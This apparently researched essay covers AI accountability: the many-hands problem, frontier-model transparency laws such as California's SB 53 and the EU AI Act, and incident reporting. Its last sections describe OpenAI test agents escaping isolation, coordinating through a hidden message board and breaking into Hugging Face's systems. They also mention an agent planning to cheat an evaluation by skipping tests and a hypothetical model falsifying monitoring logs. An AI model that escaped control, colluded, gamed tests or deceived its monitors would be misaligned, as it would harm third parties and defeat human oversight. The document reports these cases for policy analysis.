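# Accountability for AI systems: how outsiders expose problems and hold developers and deployers responsible

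## What accountability requires when the evidence sits inside companies

Accountability for AI systems means obliging the organisations that build and use them to explain what the systems do, answer questions about them, and bear consequences when the answers are inadequate. The systems range from software that ranks job applicants or flags welfare claims for investigation to general-purpose models that write code and hold conversations. Statutes, courts, inspections, press investigations and employees who speak out all contribute to accountability. They all face the same difficulty because the best evidence of a system's faults (test results, incident logs, internal messages) usually belongs to the company with the most to lose from its release.

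Companies in other industries have also held evidence of harm. Tobacco manufacturers' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while the manufacturers paid for public statements stressing uncertainty. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with 63–83% accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, presents both cases as warnings because the leading AI developers know the most about what their models can do and how they might fail. The analogy is imperfect because the tobacco companies understood their product's danger fairly well, whereas Bommasani and colleagues think AI developers cannot fully understand their models' risks on their own. People outside the company who are affected by its systems hold some of the evidence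 that matters.

### An actor and a forum

Much of the academic writing on the subject uses a definition from the political scientist Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Under this definition, one party (the actor) is accountable to another (the forum) when the actor must explain and defend what it has done, the forum can question the actor and judge its answers, and the actor may suffer consequences. For an AI company, the forum might be a regulator, a court, a legislature, the company's own board or the public.

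Voluntary safety disclosures do not meet the definition because the company has no obligation to make them, and a press release does not because it allows no questions. Scholars have disagreed about whether the definition should include consequences. Bovens includes them because the possibility of a sanction separates being held to account from the "non-committal provision of information". The possibility is enough even if nobody imposes the sanction, and having to explain oneself in front of television cameras can count as a sanction. The sanction can also come from someone other than the forum that asked the questions. An audit office can expose waste that only parliament has the power to punish, and a newspaper that exposes a faulty AI system similarly depends on regulators, courts or customers to impose consequences.

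Bovens was writing about European public bodies, whose officials mostly have to answer to somebody already. A private company may not have to answer to anyone until an outsider learns that there is something to ask about. For AI, it therefore helps to start earlier and consider four steps: someone notices a problem, that person can say so, someone competent checks the claim, and consequences follow. If each step had a 70% chance of success once the previous one had succeeded, about one problem in four would lead to consequences. Real cases are less predictable, since a visible penalty may encourage the next person to speak, but the example shows how a system can let most problems through even when each step usually works.

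### Developers, deployers and two kinds of harm

A developer builds or trains an AI model. A deployer, such as an employer, a hospital or a welfare office, uses an AI system on or for other people. One company can be both. The EU's AI Act gives developers and deployers different duties. According to *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026), deployers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk must follow the instructions for use and assign human oversight to people with the competence and authority to exercise it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that a company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system becomes its "provider", the Act's word for a developer.

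The developer knows how it trained and tested the model, while the deployer knows whom the system turned down. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a deployer may be unaware of risks that its suppliers built in. The supplier may withhold what it knows, most likely for commercial confidentiality. It may not know that it has created a risk. Or the risk may arise only when components from several suppliers work together.

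Who can start the accountability process also depends on the kind of harm. When a welfare office wrongly refuses someone a benefit, that person gets a letter and has a reason to complain, but it is hard to show that the refusal is part of a pattern. When a model could give real help to someone planning a biological attack, there is no victim to complain before the attack, and the evidence may consist of a test score and an engineer's unease about it. Insiders or outside testers therefore have to raise the problem early.

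### Who can see what

Employees and contractors see the most evidence, including the tests, the arguments over what they mean, and the decision to release a system anyway. Although they are insiders, they matter to outside scrutiny because they can disclose what they know. In 2018, Christopher Wylie, formerly of the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, described how the firm had harvested about 50 million Facebook profiles to target political advertising. His disclosures led to federal inquiries in the United States. Sonia Katyal, in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), counts Wylie among the few technology whistleblowers who had risked liability for breaking a nondisclosure agreement.

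Independent researchers see only what a system does when they use it, unless the developer has released the model itself for download. They can still test it systematically, for example by putting the same question to a model a thousand times with one detail changed, which no ordinary user would do. Bommasani and colleagues add that thousands of people are willing to do such work, and that they have a wider range of backgrounds than any company's staff and don't share its commercial interests.

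People affected by a decision know their own circumstances and can often tell at once that it rests on a false fact, but they can't see how other people were treated. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaigning legal organisation, filed a charge alleging that a Facebook tool let employers show advertisements for jobs such as roofing and driving to men only. Katyal relates that its lawyers struggled to identify women as plaintiffs because, as one of them explained, "You don't know, as a Facebook user, what you're not seeing." Advocacy groups and journalists fill part of this gap by collecting many people's experiences and looking for patterns.

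### The problem of many hands

Even when the evidence comes out, it may be unclear who is responsible for the harm. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described several barriers to accountability in a society that depends on computers, including the problem of "many hands". When many people contribute to a system, the person nearest the harm is often not the one whose decision led to it. Her standard example was the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine whose faults caused deaths and injuries at several hospitals in the 1980s. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac 25*, US regulators afterwards restructured their reporting requirements for radiation equipment.

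Nissenbaum returned to the argument in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), a paper she co-wrote. It describes four levels at which the problem arises. No one person in a company makes all the decisions about a product. Different teams write different parts of the software and take other parts from outside the company. Programs rely on other programs, which may be unreliable. Software also runs on hardware, so investigators cannot always tell whether the code or the machine failed.

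Machine learning involves more people at every stage. One group turns a business problem into something a model can predict, another picks the data, a third trains many versions and keeps whichever scores best on a chosen measure, and a fourth monitors the system in use. A bias can enter with the data and grow when the developers select a version. Many companies also start from another company's general-purpose model, which many people helped build. According to the research that *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reviews, each party therefore takes responsibility for the component it controls and may ignore harms elsewhere in the chain.

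Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) conclude in *No One to Blame* that some arrangements make accountability unachievable, however hard people try, until the arrangements themselves change. They draw on 15 academic papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals. Their main case concerns OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. After a volunteer maintainer of a popular Python library rejected an agent's code, the agent published a personal attack on the maintainer. For more than a week, nobody could identify the person operating the agent.

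That case is a real gap, but it does not generalise well to companies with a registered address. Bovens lists several ways to handle the problem of many hands. The simplest is to hold the organisation liable for the collective outcome without first working out which official did what. A forum can also make the head of the organisation answer for everyone, or judge each individual by their own contribution. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing a harm back through borrowed models as a technical challenge that engineers can address.

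Liability for the organisation as a whole works less well when two organisations blame each other. One engineer whom Nguyen and colleagues interviewed compared AI developers to Boeing blaming a supplier: "I am just using someone else's component." *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented, while still holding the organisation using the system responsible first. The proposal is sensible, but a forum could apply it only after learning what each party knew, and that information is in the companies' files.

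### Why publishing information is not enough

Making companies publish more has limits as a remedy. *Seeing without knowing* (2018), by Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, lists ten, several of which apply directly to AI. Exposure does little to a company that can withstand embarrassment. Data brokers, which trade in personal information, have survived a great deal of it. A company can also hide important information among thousands of unimportant pages. Even people who can see a system may not understand it. When Google's photo software labelled Black people as gorillas, its engineers had complete access to the system and still could not say precisely where the fault was. A published description may also be out of date by the time anyone reads it, because the system has changed.

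Accountability also requires readers who can act on what is published. Kemper and Kolkman conclude in *Transparent to whom?* that nobody can hold algorithms accountable without a critical audience. Bovens argues similarly from the definition of accountability that openness gives forums the information they need but does not guarantee that any particular forum will examine it.

Publication may still change behaviour before any reader acts on it. Bovens mentions that school inspectors in Britain and the Netherlands put their reports online, and that head teachers increasingly felt obliged to account for themselves in public, even though there was little evidence that many parents acted on the reports. He gives no figures for this, and inspectors wrote those reports, which is very different from a company describing itself.

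### The case for confidentiality

Companies have decent reasons to keep some of this evidence private. Training methods and data can be expensive to develop, and a competitor could copy them from a detailed disclosure. A precise account of how to defeat a model's safeguards would help attackers do so until someone fixes the weaknesses. If a welfare office explains exactly how it detects fraud, fraudsters can use the explanation to avoid detection. Logs and training data also contain other people's conversations and details of their health and finances.

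Engineers who expect every internal message to reach a newspaper will also write down fewer worries. Ananny and Crawford, who are critical of corporate secrecy, accept that full openness can inhibit honest conversation. This reticence partly undermines accountability itself, since investigators will not find worries that nobody recorded.

Bommasani and colleagues answer most of these points, but have no specific reply on candour. A company can describe a risk in general terms without revealing the specific weakness, and can report the weakness first to those able to fix it. It loses little by publishing what its competitors already know, and it can give more sensitive material to a government office that keeps it secure. Bommasani and colleagues believe the industry could disclose much more before facing a real trade-off with security or innovation. That is plausible for safety policies and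 summaries of test results, but it is a judgement, and they don't measure how much disclosure would harm security or innovation.

Much of the dispute is then about who decides what stays confidential. Nguyen and colleagues found that companies competing on proprietary models have an incentive to resist disclosure, whether or not a document deserves protection. Their confidentiality claims may be valid, but this incentive makes them poorly suited to judge those claims alone.

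### A hiring tool, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a software company (the developer) sells a model that scores job applications, and a supermarket chain (the deployer) interviews everyone who scores above a cut-off. The model has learned from past hiring decisions to favour recent graduation dates. The chain interviews 300 of 1,000 applicants under 50, compared with 180 of 1,000 older applicants with similar qualifications.

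Someone has to notice the bias before anyone can be held responsible for it. A rejected 57-year-old sees only one email. A fair tool that interviewed 30% of all applicants would have rejected this applicant 70% of the time, and the biased tool does so 82% of the time, so the email raises the odds of bias by a factor of only about 1.17. The pattern is clear in the other 1,999 results, but the applicant cannot see them. The chain has those results but has never sorted them by age, and the developer never receives the applicants' ages, so the process can end here even if no one has hidden anything.

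Suppose an analyst at the developer obtains the chain's records, runs the comparison and finds the gap. The analyst's manager wants to wait for the next version, and the analyst has signed a nondisclosure agreement. Whistleblower law may or may not protect a report of this kind. If the analyst decides the risk of reporting is too great, nobody outside the developer learns of the gap and the chain keeps rejecting people.

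If the analyst does go to a reporter, the developer replies that older applicants asked for fewer evening shifts. That might be true, and a fair process has to be able to find out. This takes the chain's records, the developer's model and a statistician who can compare applicants with the same availability. But the chain cites its applicants' privacy to withhold the records, and the developer cites trade secrets to withhold the model. The developer may also have updated the model since then without keeping a copy of the old one. An agency that cannot get past these obstacles cannot determine whether the accusation is true.

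Suppose finally that the agency obtains all the evidence and confirms the bias. The chain says it relied on the developer's expertise, and the developer says the chain chose the cut-off. Liability rules determine whether either defense succeeds, and if both do, the rejected applicants get nothing. A penalty against the chain alone would still let the developer keep selling the same model to other employers.

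## What developers must publish about their models and safety practices

In the hiring example, outsiders had to extract all the evidence after the harm had begun. Companies that train the most capable general-purpose models now have to publish some evidence in advance. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act has its own rules for general-purpose models.

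These laws build on documents that companies had already begun to publish voluntarily. A safety framework explains how a developer assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Twelve companies published one after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). A system card describes a particular model's tests, abilities, risks and safeguards. California's legislators made such reporting mandatory because they concluded that some developers' reporting was too inconsistent or thin to protect the public.

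### Which companies and models SB 53 covers

SB 53 uses training computation to identify the most capable models. It defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would have to run continuously for about 116 days to reach that threshold. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which are further rounds of training that adapt a model to particular tasks or ways of behaving.

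A company becomes a "frontier developer" once it has started to train such a model. If the company and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and most of the law's duties apply to it. A smaller frontier developer has to publish only a short factual report with each new frontier model. It must also report serious incidents to the state, but the law's fines do not apply to it.

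### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Large developers have to explain how they manage "catastrophic risk", which SB 53 defines narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or release of one, will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

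- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government and information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model. It also excludes harm that a model causes together with other software if the model's contribution was not material. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

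These limits exclude many harms. A model that contributed to 60 deaths in 60 separate incidents would not meet the definition. On a plain reading, a devastating cyberattack in which criminals closely directed the model would not meet it either, because the clause on cyberattacks requires the absence of meaningful human oversight. The definition also excludes biased hiring software, so a rejected job applicant will find almost nothing useful in a safety framework. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) explains that other laws deal with discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data, and that they mostly regulate how people use a system rather than how a developer builds it.

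### The framework, the model report and the ban on false statements

A large developer must publish its framework on its website and follow it. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews those safeguards before releasing the model or using it extensively inside the company. It must also cover how the company uses outside assessors, responds to serious incidents, and protects unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The developer must address the risk that a model it uses internally will get around the company's own oversight. It must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

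SB 53 requires little more than a description of the company's approach to each subject. It does not set a limit on acceptable risk or specify a test that every model must pass.

A developer must publish the second document by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must list basic facts such as the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A developer can comply with the law by including all this information in a system card.

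Developers do not have to publish a report on a model they use only internally, although it may be more capable than any model on sale. Large developers instead send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months. The state's public records law does not cover these summaries, so journalists cannot request them.

SB 53 also forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. Both rules apply to interviews and blog posts as well as to the required documents, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A law like this would have applied to the tobacco manufacturers, who misled the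 public about the dangers of smoking, but it does less about a company that avoids researching its product's dangers.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's legislature first passed a broader law than California's. Its version covered distilled models, which learn from a larger model's outputs, and had a separate test based on the cost of computation. Amendments in March 2026 removed both and adopted California's wording. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, identifies two main remaining differences: New York requires more detailed frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, compared with 15 days in California.

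Illinois uses the same thresholds and adds a yearly independent audit. Large developers' reports must include machine-readable summaries, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which describes the bill before the governor signed it. These summaries could help researchers compare companies without copying figures from long documents. Law firms give different starting dates. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 for the act, while Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the framework and audit provisions a year later. The later date would matter little to companies that already publish a framework under SB 53.

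The EU sets its threshold ten times lower than SB 53 does. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, although the developer can try to show that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The European Commission can also designate smaller models case by case, according to Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*. Developers can meet their obligations by signing a code of practice, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Meta declined, so it must show compliance another way. The code covers harmful manipulation, which SB 53 does not mention, and it covers offensive hacking whether or not a human directs the model.

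| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Code from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Models | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^25, unless the developer rebuts the presumption; the Commission can add others |
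| Stricter tier | Revenue above $500 million | Same | Same | No revenue test |
| Safety framework | Public | Public, in more detail | Public | Goes to the EU's AI Office; public summary where necessary |
| Report on each new model | Public | Public | Public | Goes to the AI Office; public summary where necessary |
| Summary of training data | Not required | Not required | Not required | Public |
| Routine check on compliance | No clear mechanism | No clear mechanism | Yearly independent audit | AI Office can request information and access to test models |

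The state laws and the EU rules therefore provide evidence to different audiences. Americans can read a company's framework but have no right to question the company about it. The EU's AI Office can question companies, but the code requires signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. However, Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, which none of the three state laws requires.

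The state duties may change. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) points out that all three states let developers satisfy some duties by meeting an equivalent federal standard. In California this option covers only incident reporting, so a company could not use it to avoid publishing a framework. Congress could still override the state laws altogether.

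### Whether the compute threshold still finds the right models

The Biden administration introduced the 10^26 figure in a 2023 executive order, when no model on the market had reached it. According to the Center for Data Innovation, xAI's Grok 3 was the first to pass it, in February 2025, and the research group Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If those projections are right, a rule that uses this threshold will soon apply to ordinary models as well as the few exceptional ones it was meant for.

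Anthropic then disclosed evidence of the opposite problem. On 4 December 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site IT之家, adds, citing Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, that these included some models that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. McCandlish also said that outsiders had generally overestimated the computation used for Claude. If Epoch's projections rest on similar estimates, they may also be too high.

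Anthropic almost certainly remains a large frontier developer. One model above the threshold is enough, as is one training run that the company intended to take above it. SB 53 has no provision for a company to drop out by training smaller models later. Kaplan's "most" also implies that some models used more. A commenter in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, guessed that these include Anthropic's largest models, but relied on the kind of outside estimates that McCandlish had just called too high. Kodama and Chen list Anthropic among the companies that SB 53 governs.

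The duty to publish a report under SB 53 applies to each frontier model separately. For example, a large developer might have three models. The biggest took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. The middle one took 8 × 10^25 in its original run and 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. The smallest took 6 × 10^25 in total. The developer must publish reports on the biggest and the middle one but not on the smallest, even if the smallest is the newest and most capable. The developer's framework doesn't have to cover the smallest model either, and the law encourages but does not require the developer to report serious incidents involving it. If the developer trained the smallest model on the biggest one's outputs, the smallest may have inherited many of the biggest one's abilities, but SB 53 does not mention adding the computation behind the biggest model to the smallest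 model's total.

Like that smallest model, most Claude models of 2026 are apparently not ones for which SB 53 requires Anthropic to publish system cards, though it can choose to. McCandlish said that relying on the threshold alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, outside regulation. In Europe, any of these models trained with more than 10^25 operations would still be presumed to pose systemic risk.

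Outsiders cannot easily work out which models California's law covers, because the leading laboratories usually keep their training computation secret for competitive reasons. If a company publishes no report on a new model, outsiders may not know whether it has broken the law or the model is below the law's computation threshold. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions, and it must consider whether outsiders could verify them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025) notes that earlier drafts let the attorney general update the definitions, but the final version leaves any change to the legislature. The European Commission can amend the EU threshold without a new act of parliament.

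Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 operations since June 2026. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November that such a threshold could raise costs for smaller developers and so favour better-funded ones. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that the threshold is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 operations used for leading models. Kaplan's disclosure four days later weakens that comparison, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than a tenth of 10^27. The effect on costs is a separate issue that depends on the rest of the law. With California's revenue test, a small developer above a lower threshold would have to provide only the list of basic facts and incident reports. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most companies, because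 Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently.

The Center for Data Innovation would prefer a definition based on what models can do. That would address the danger directly, but a developer would have to test a model before knowing whether the law covered it, whereas it can estimate computation before training starts. The law could instead apply the publication duties to every general-purpose model that a large frontier developer releases. SB 53's whistleblower provisions already work roughly this way, since they cover catastrophic risks from any of a frontier developer's general-purpose models. The change would cover some harmless small models, but a company with more than $500 million in revenue can afford a short report on each.

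### How outsiders grade the documents

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which began at Stanford University, scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about how they build their models and how people use them. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but its researchers had changed some of the questions and added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, so the fall does not necessarily mean that the same companies became more secretive. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Training data and training computation were among the subjects developers disclosed least about, which is a problem for laws that use computation to decide who must report.

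A high score on the index means that a company discloses a lot, whatever the disclosures reveal. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation SaferAI, looked instead at what safety frameworks commit companies to do. They scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each of the 780 scores, they recorded the supporting passages and their reasoning, so that a company or another researcher can dispute a particular judgement.

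Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Comparing a young industry with nuclear power may be harsh, so Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it matched the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion. This comparison is more persuasive than the raw scores because it measures companies only against what at least one competitor has promised. The gap was widest in governance, which includes who makes decisions and who can challenge them. A company matching the best commitments there would score 75%, while the median company scored 20%.

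Most companies scored close to zero on looking for unknown dangers. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without explaining how to measure severity. In their frameworks, companies often wrote that they "may consider" a major step such as pausing development. Several judged risk relative to competitors, which would let standards fall across the whole industry. Some had also weakened their commitments without a clear explanation. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a justification for any material change, but it sets no standard for the justification.

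Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the grades have limits. They measure what a company's document commits it to, which may differ from what the company does, and the scoring involves judgement. The criteria follow an earlier proposal by Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study, and others, so the frameworks were graded against a template that most of the companies had never agreed to use. The study appeared just before SB 53 took effect, so a new round of grading could test whether legal liability has made companies more precise or more cautious about what they promise.

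### Enforcing a promise that the company wrote

SB 53 lets each company write the standard that the state will hold it to, which gives companies a reason to be more cautious about what they promise. Suppose one developer promises not to release a model that gives non-experts more than a specified amount of help with a biological weapon until two outside laboratories have approved the model's safeguards. Another promises to "consider appropriate measures" if the risk is severe. The first developer takes on more legal risk by being more careful, because the state could prove a violation by showing that only one laboratory had approved the safeguards, but would struggle to prove that the second developer broke its promise.

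Even a promise that a company writes for itself is arguably more valuable when the state can enforce it. Before SB 53, a company that ignored its framework mainly risked embarrassment. Kodama and Chen stress that the commitments are now legally binding and that the state can fine a large developer for breaking them. Stelling and colleagues are less sure how much this achieves, because it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. A company can also revise a promise it no longer wants to keep. Since it has 30 days to publish the change, it could release a model under the weaker version before outsiders know about it.

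Supporters of the approach also argue that legislators don't yet know enough to write detailed safety rules. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, compares the three state laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) and calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies check their claims. Bommasani and colleagues had proposed this approach in their report for California's governor.

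The argument holds only if someone checks what developers publish. The Carnegie report leaves some basic choices open, including which companies the rules should cover and how detailed the frameworks should be, and it calls for California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. Two of the report's writers, who helped design this approach, have since taken new jobs, one at the state office that receives the reports and the other at Anthropic, which is subject to the rules.

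SB 53's modest requirements were also a political choice. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that legislators weakened SB 53, its successor, after the technology industry lobbied them. Newsom said the law "does a little, not enough."

Redaction makes the published documents harder to check. SB 53 lets a developer remove whatever it considers necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing what it is protecting. It must also keep the full text for five years, so an investigator can recover the missing passages later. But the developer makes the first decision about what to hide, and the law sets up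 no routine review of the unredacted documents.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that, without a systematic way to verify compliance, enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Illinois's audits are meant to provide that verification from 2028. Until then, a specific framework makes informal enforcement easier, because an engineer who sees the company skip a test can point to the sentence that promised it, and an official who receives the tip does not have to decide from scratch whether the test was necessary.

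## Reporting dangerous incidents to authorities and the public

Authorities learn what has gone wrong from incident reports, ideally early enough for officials and other companies to prevent a repeat. SB 53 requires such reports, but after OpenAI's models escaped from a test in July 2026 and broke into another company's systems, a state official said the law did not require one.

### A report under SB 53, step by step

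Developers must report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four things:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- harm results from a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or injury results;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

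Only the deception clause can apply when nobody has been harmed, and it excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. The act's whistleblower provisions, as reproduced by FindLaw, contain a slightly different list that also includes property damage after tampering with a model's weights.

Suppose a frontier developer discovers on 1 March that one of its models has been falsifying the logs that engineers use to monitor it. The company must decide whether this demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. If it does, the company has 15 days, until 16 March, to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. Under the reporting section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, the form covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The company may amend the report as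 it learns more. If it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an authority suited to the danger, such as the police.

A report this short may not explain why an AI agent misbehaved. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends examining the tools the agent could use, the reasoning it wrote out before acting, and how the developer trained it. In one example, an agent with access to a user's computer made unintended changes that left the computer unusable. In another, an OpenAI agent's written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on an evaluation by skipping tests. A developer can include such evidence in its report to California, but the reporting section doesn't require it.

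Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a portal where both developers and members of the public can file reports confidentially. The law requires Cal OES to review developers' reports but lets it decide whether to review those from the public.

The reports are exempt from public records requests. The office or the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency, after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets, security or public safety.

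The law provides for a yearly summary to the legislature and the governor, containing only anonymised, aggregated information about incidents the office has reviewed. California Agency Reports lists the first as due on 1 January 2027. There are so few frontier developers that the office may struggle to make the summary both anonymous and informative. Specialists may guess which company was involved if the summary describes how a model deceived its developer, but other developers will learn little if it gives only a total. The summary should at least help to answer a complaint from Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee. Bauer-Kahan told a hearing in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

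### Deadlines in New York, Europe and Washington

New York will give developers one-fifth as much time as California does to report a dangerous incident. Its officials will learn of dangers sooner, but developers will have less time to investigate and will probably have to correct more of their first reports.

The EU AI Act creates two separate duties to report serious incidents. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report them "without undue delay", and the code of practice adds specific deadlines for the companies that have signed it. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as hiring software.

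| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, since January 2026 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | Office of Emergency Services; another suitable authority for imminent danger |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | State government |
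| EU Article 55, since August 2025 | Developers of models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | Under the code: 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU Article 73, originally from August 2026 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority |
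| US securities rules | Publicly traded companies | Cybersecurity incidents that are material to investors | 4 business days after deciding that the incident is material | Investors, through a public filing |

Unlike California's, the European definition of a serious incident includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a hiring tool that illegally discriminated against older applicants could require a report even if it injured nobody. Article 55 is already enforceable, but Article 73 is less settled because in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules it depends on, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring.

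The United States has no federal law that generally requires AI developers to report dangerous behaviour by their models. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, explain that companies must work out whether an event falls under a more general law. Every state requires companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information, and the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misrepresents the safety of its systems. But a developer that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to tell anyone if no personal data has leaked and no investors or consumers have been harmed. Members of Congress have introduced a bill that would require reports of model behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight.

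### How the Hugging Face intrusion became known

OpenAI reduced the safeguards on several models to measure their full abilities on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking problems. It ran the models in environments isolated from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that should have worked separately found a way to leave messages for one another, reached the internet and looked for answers to the problems. They broke into Hugging Face's systems because they inferred the company might hold the solutions. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local's account of an investigation by the research organisation METR.

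| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, fixes some weaknesses and resumes testing |
| 10–12 July | Agents find Hugging Face credentials online and break into the company's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
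| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents' activity, and then to the connection with Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a full technical report, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |

The public first learned of the intrusion from its victim, Hugging Face, which had detected and stopped the attack and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI linked it to its own models. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attack events with leading AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work. Hugging Face instead ran a downloadable model on its own machines. A smaller company might not have managed this, and The Record notes that OpenAI might not have identified the attack without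 Hugging Face's analysis.

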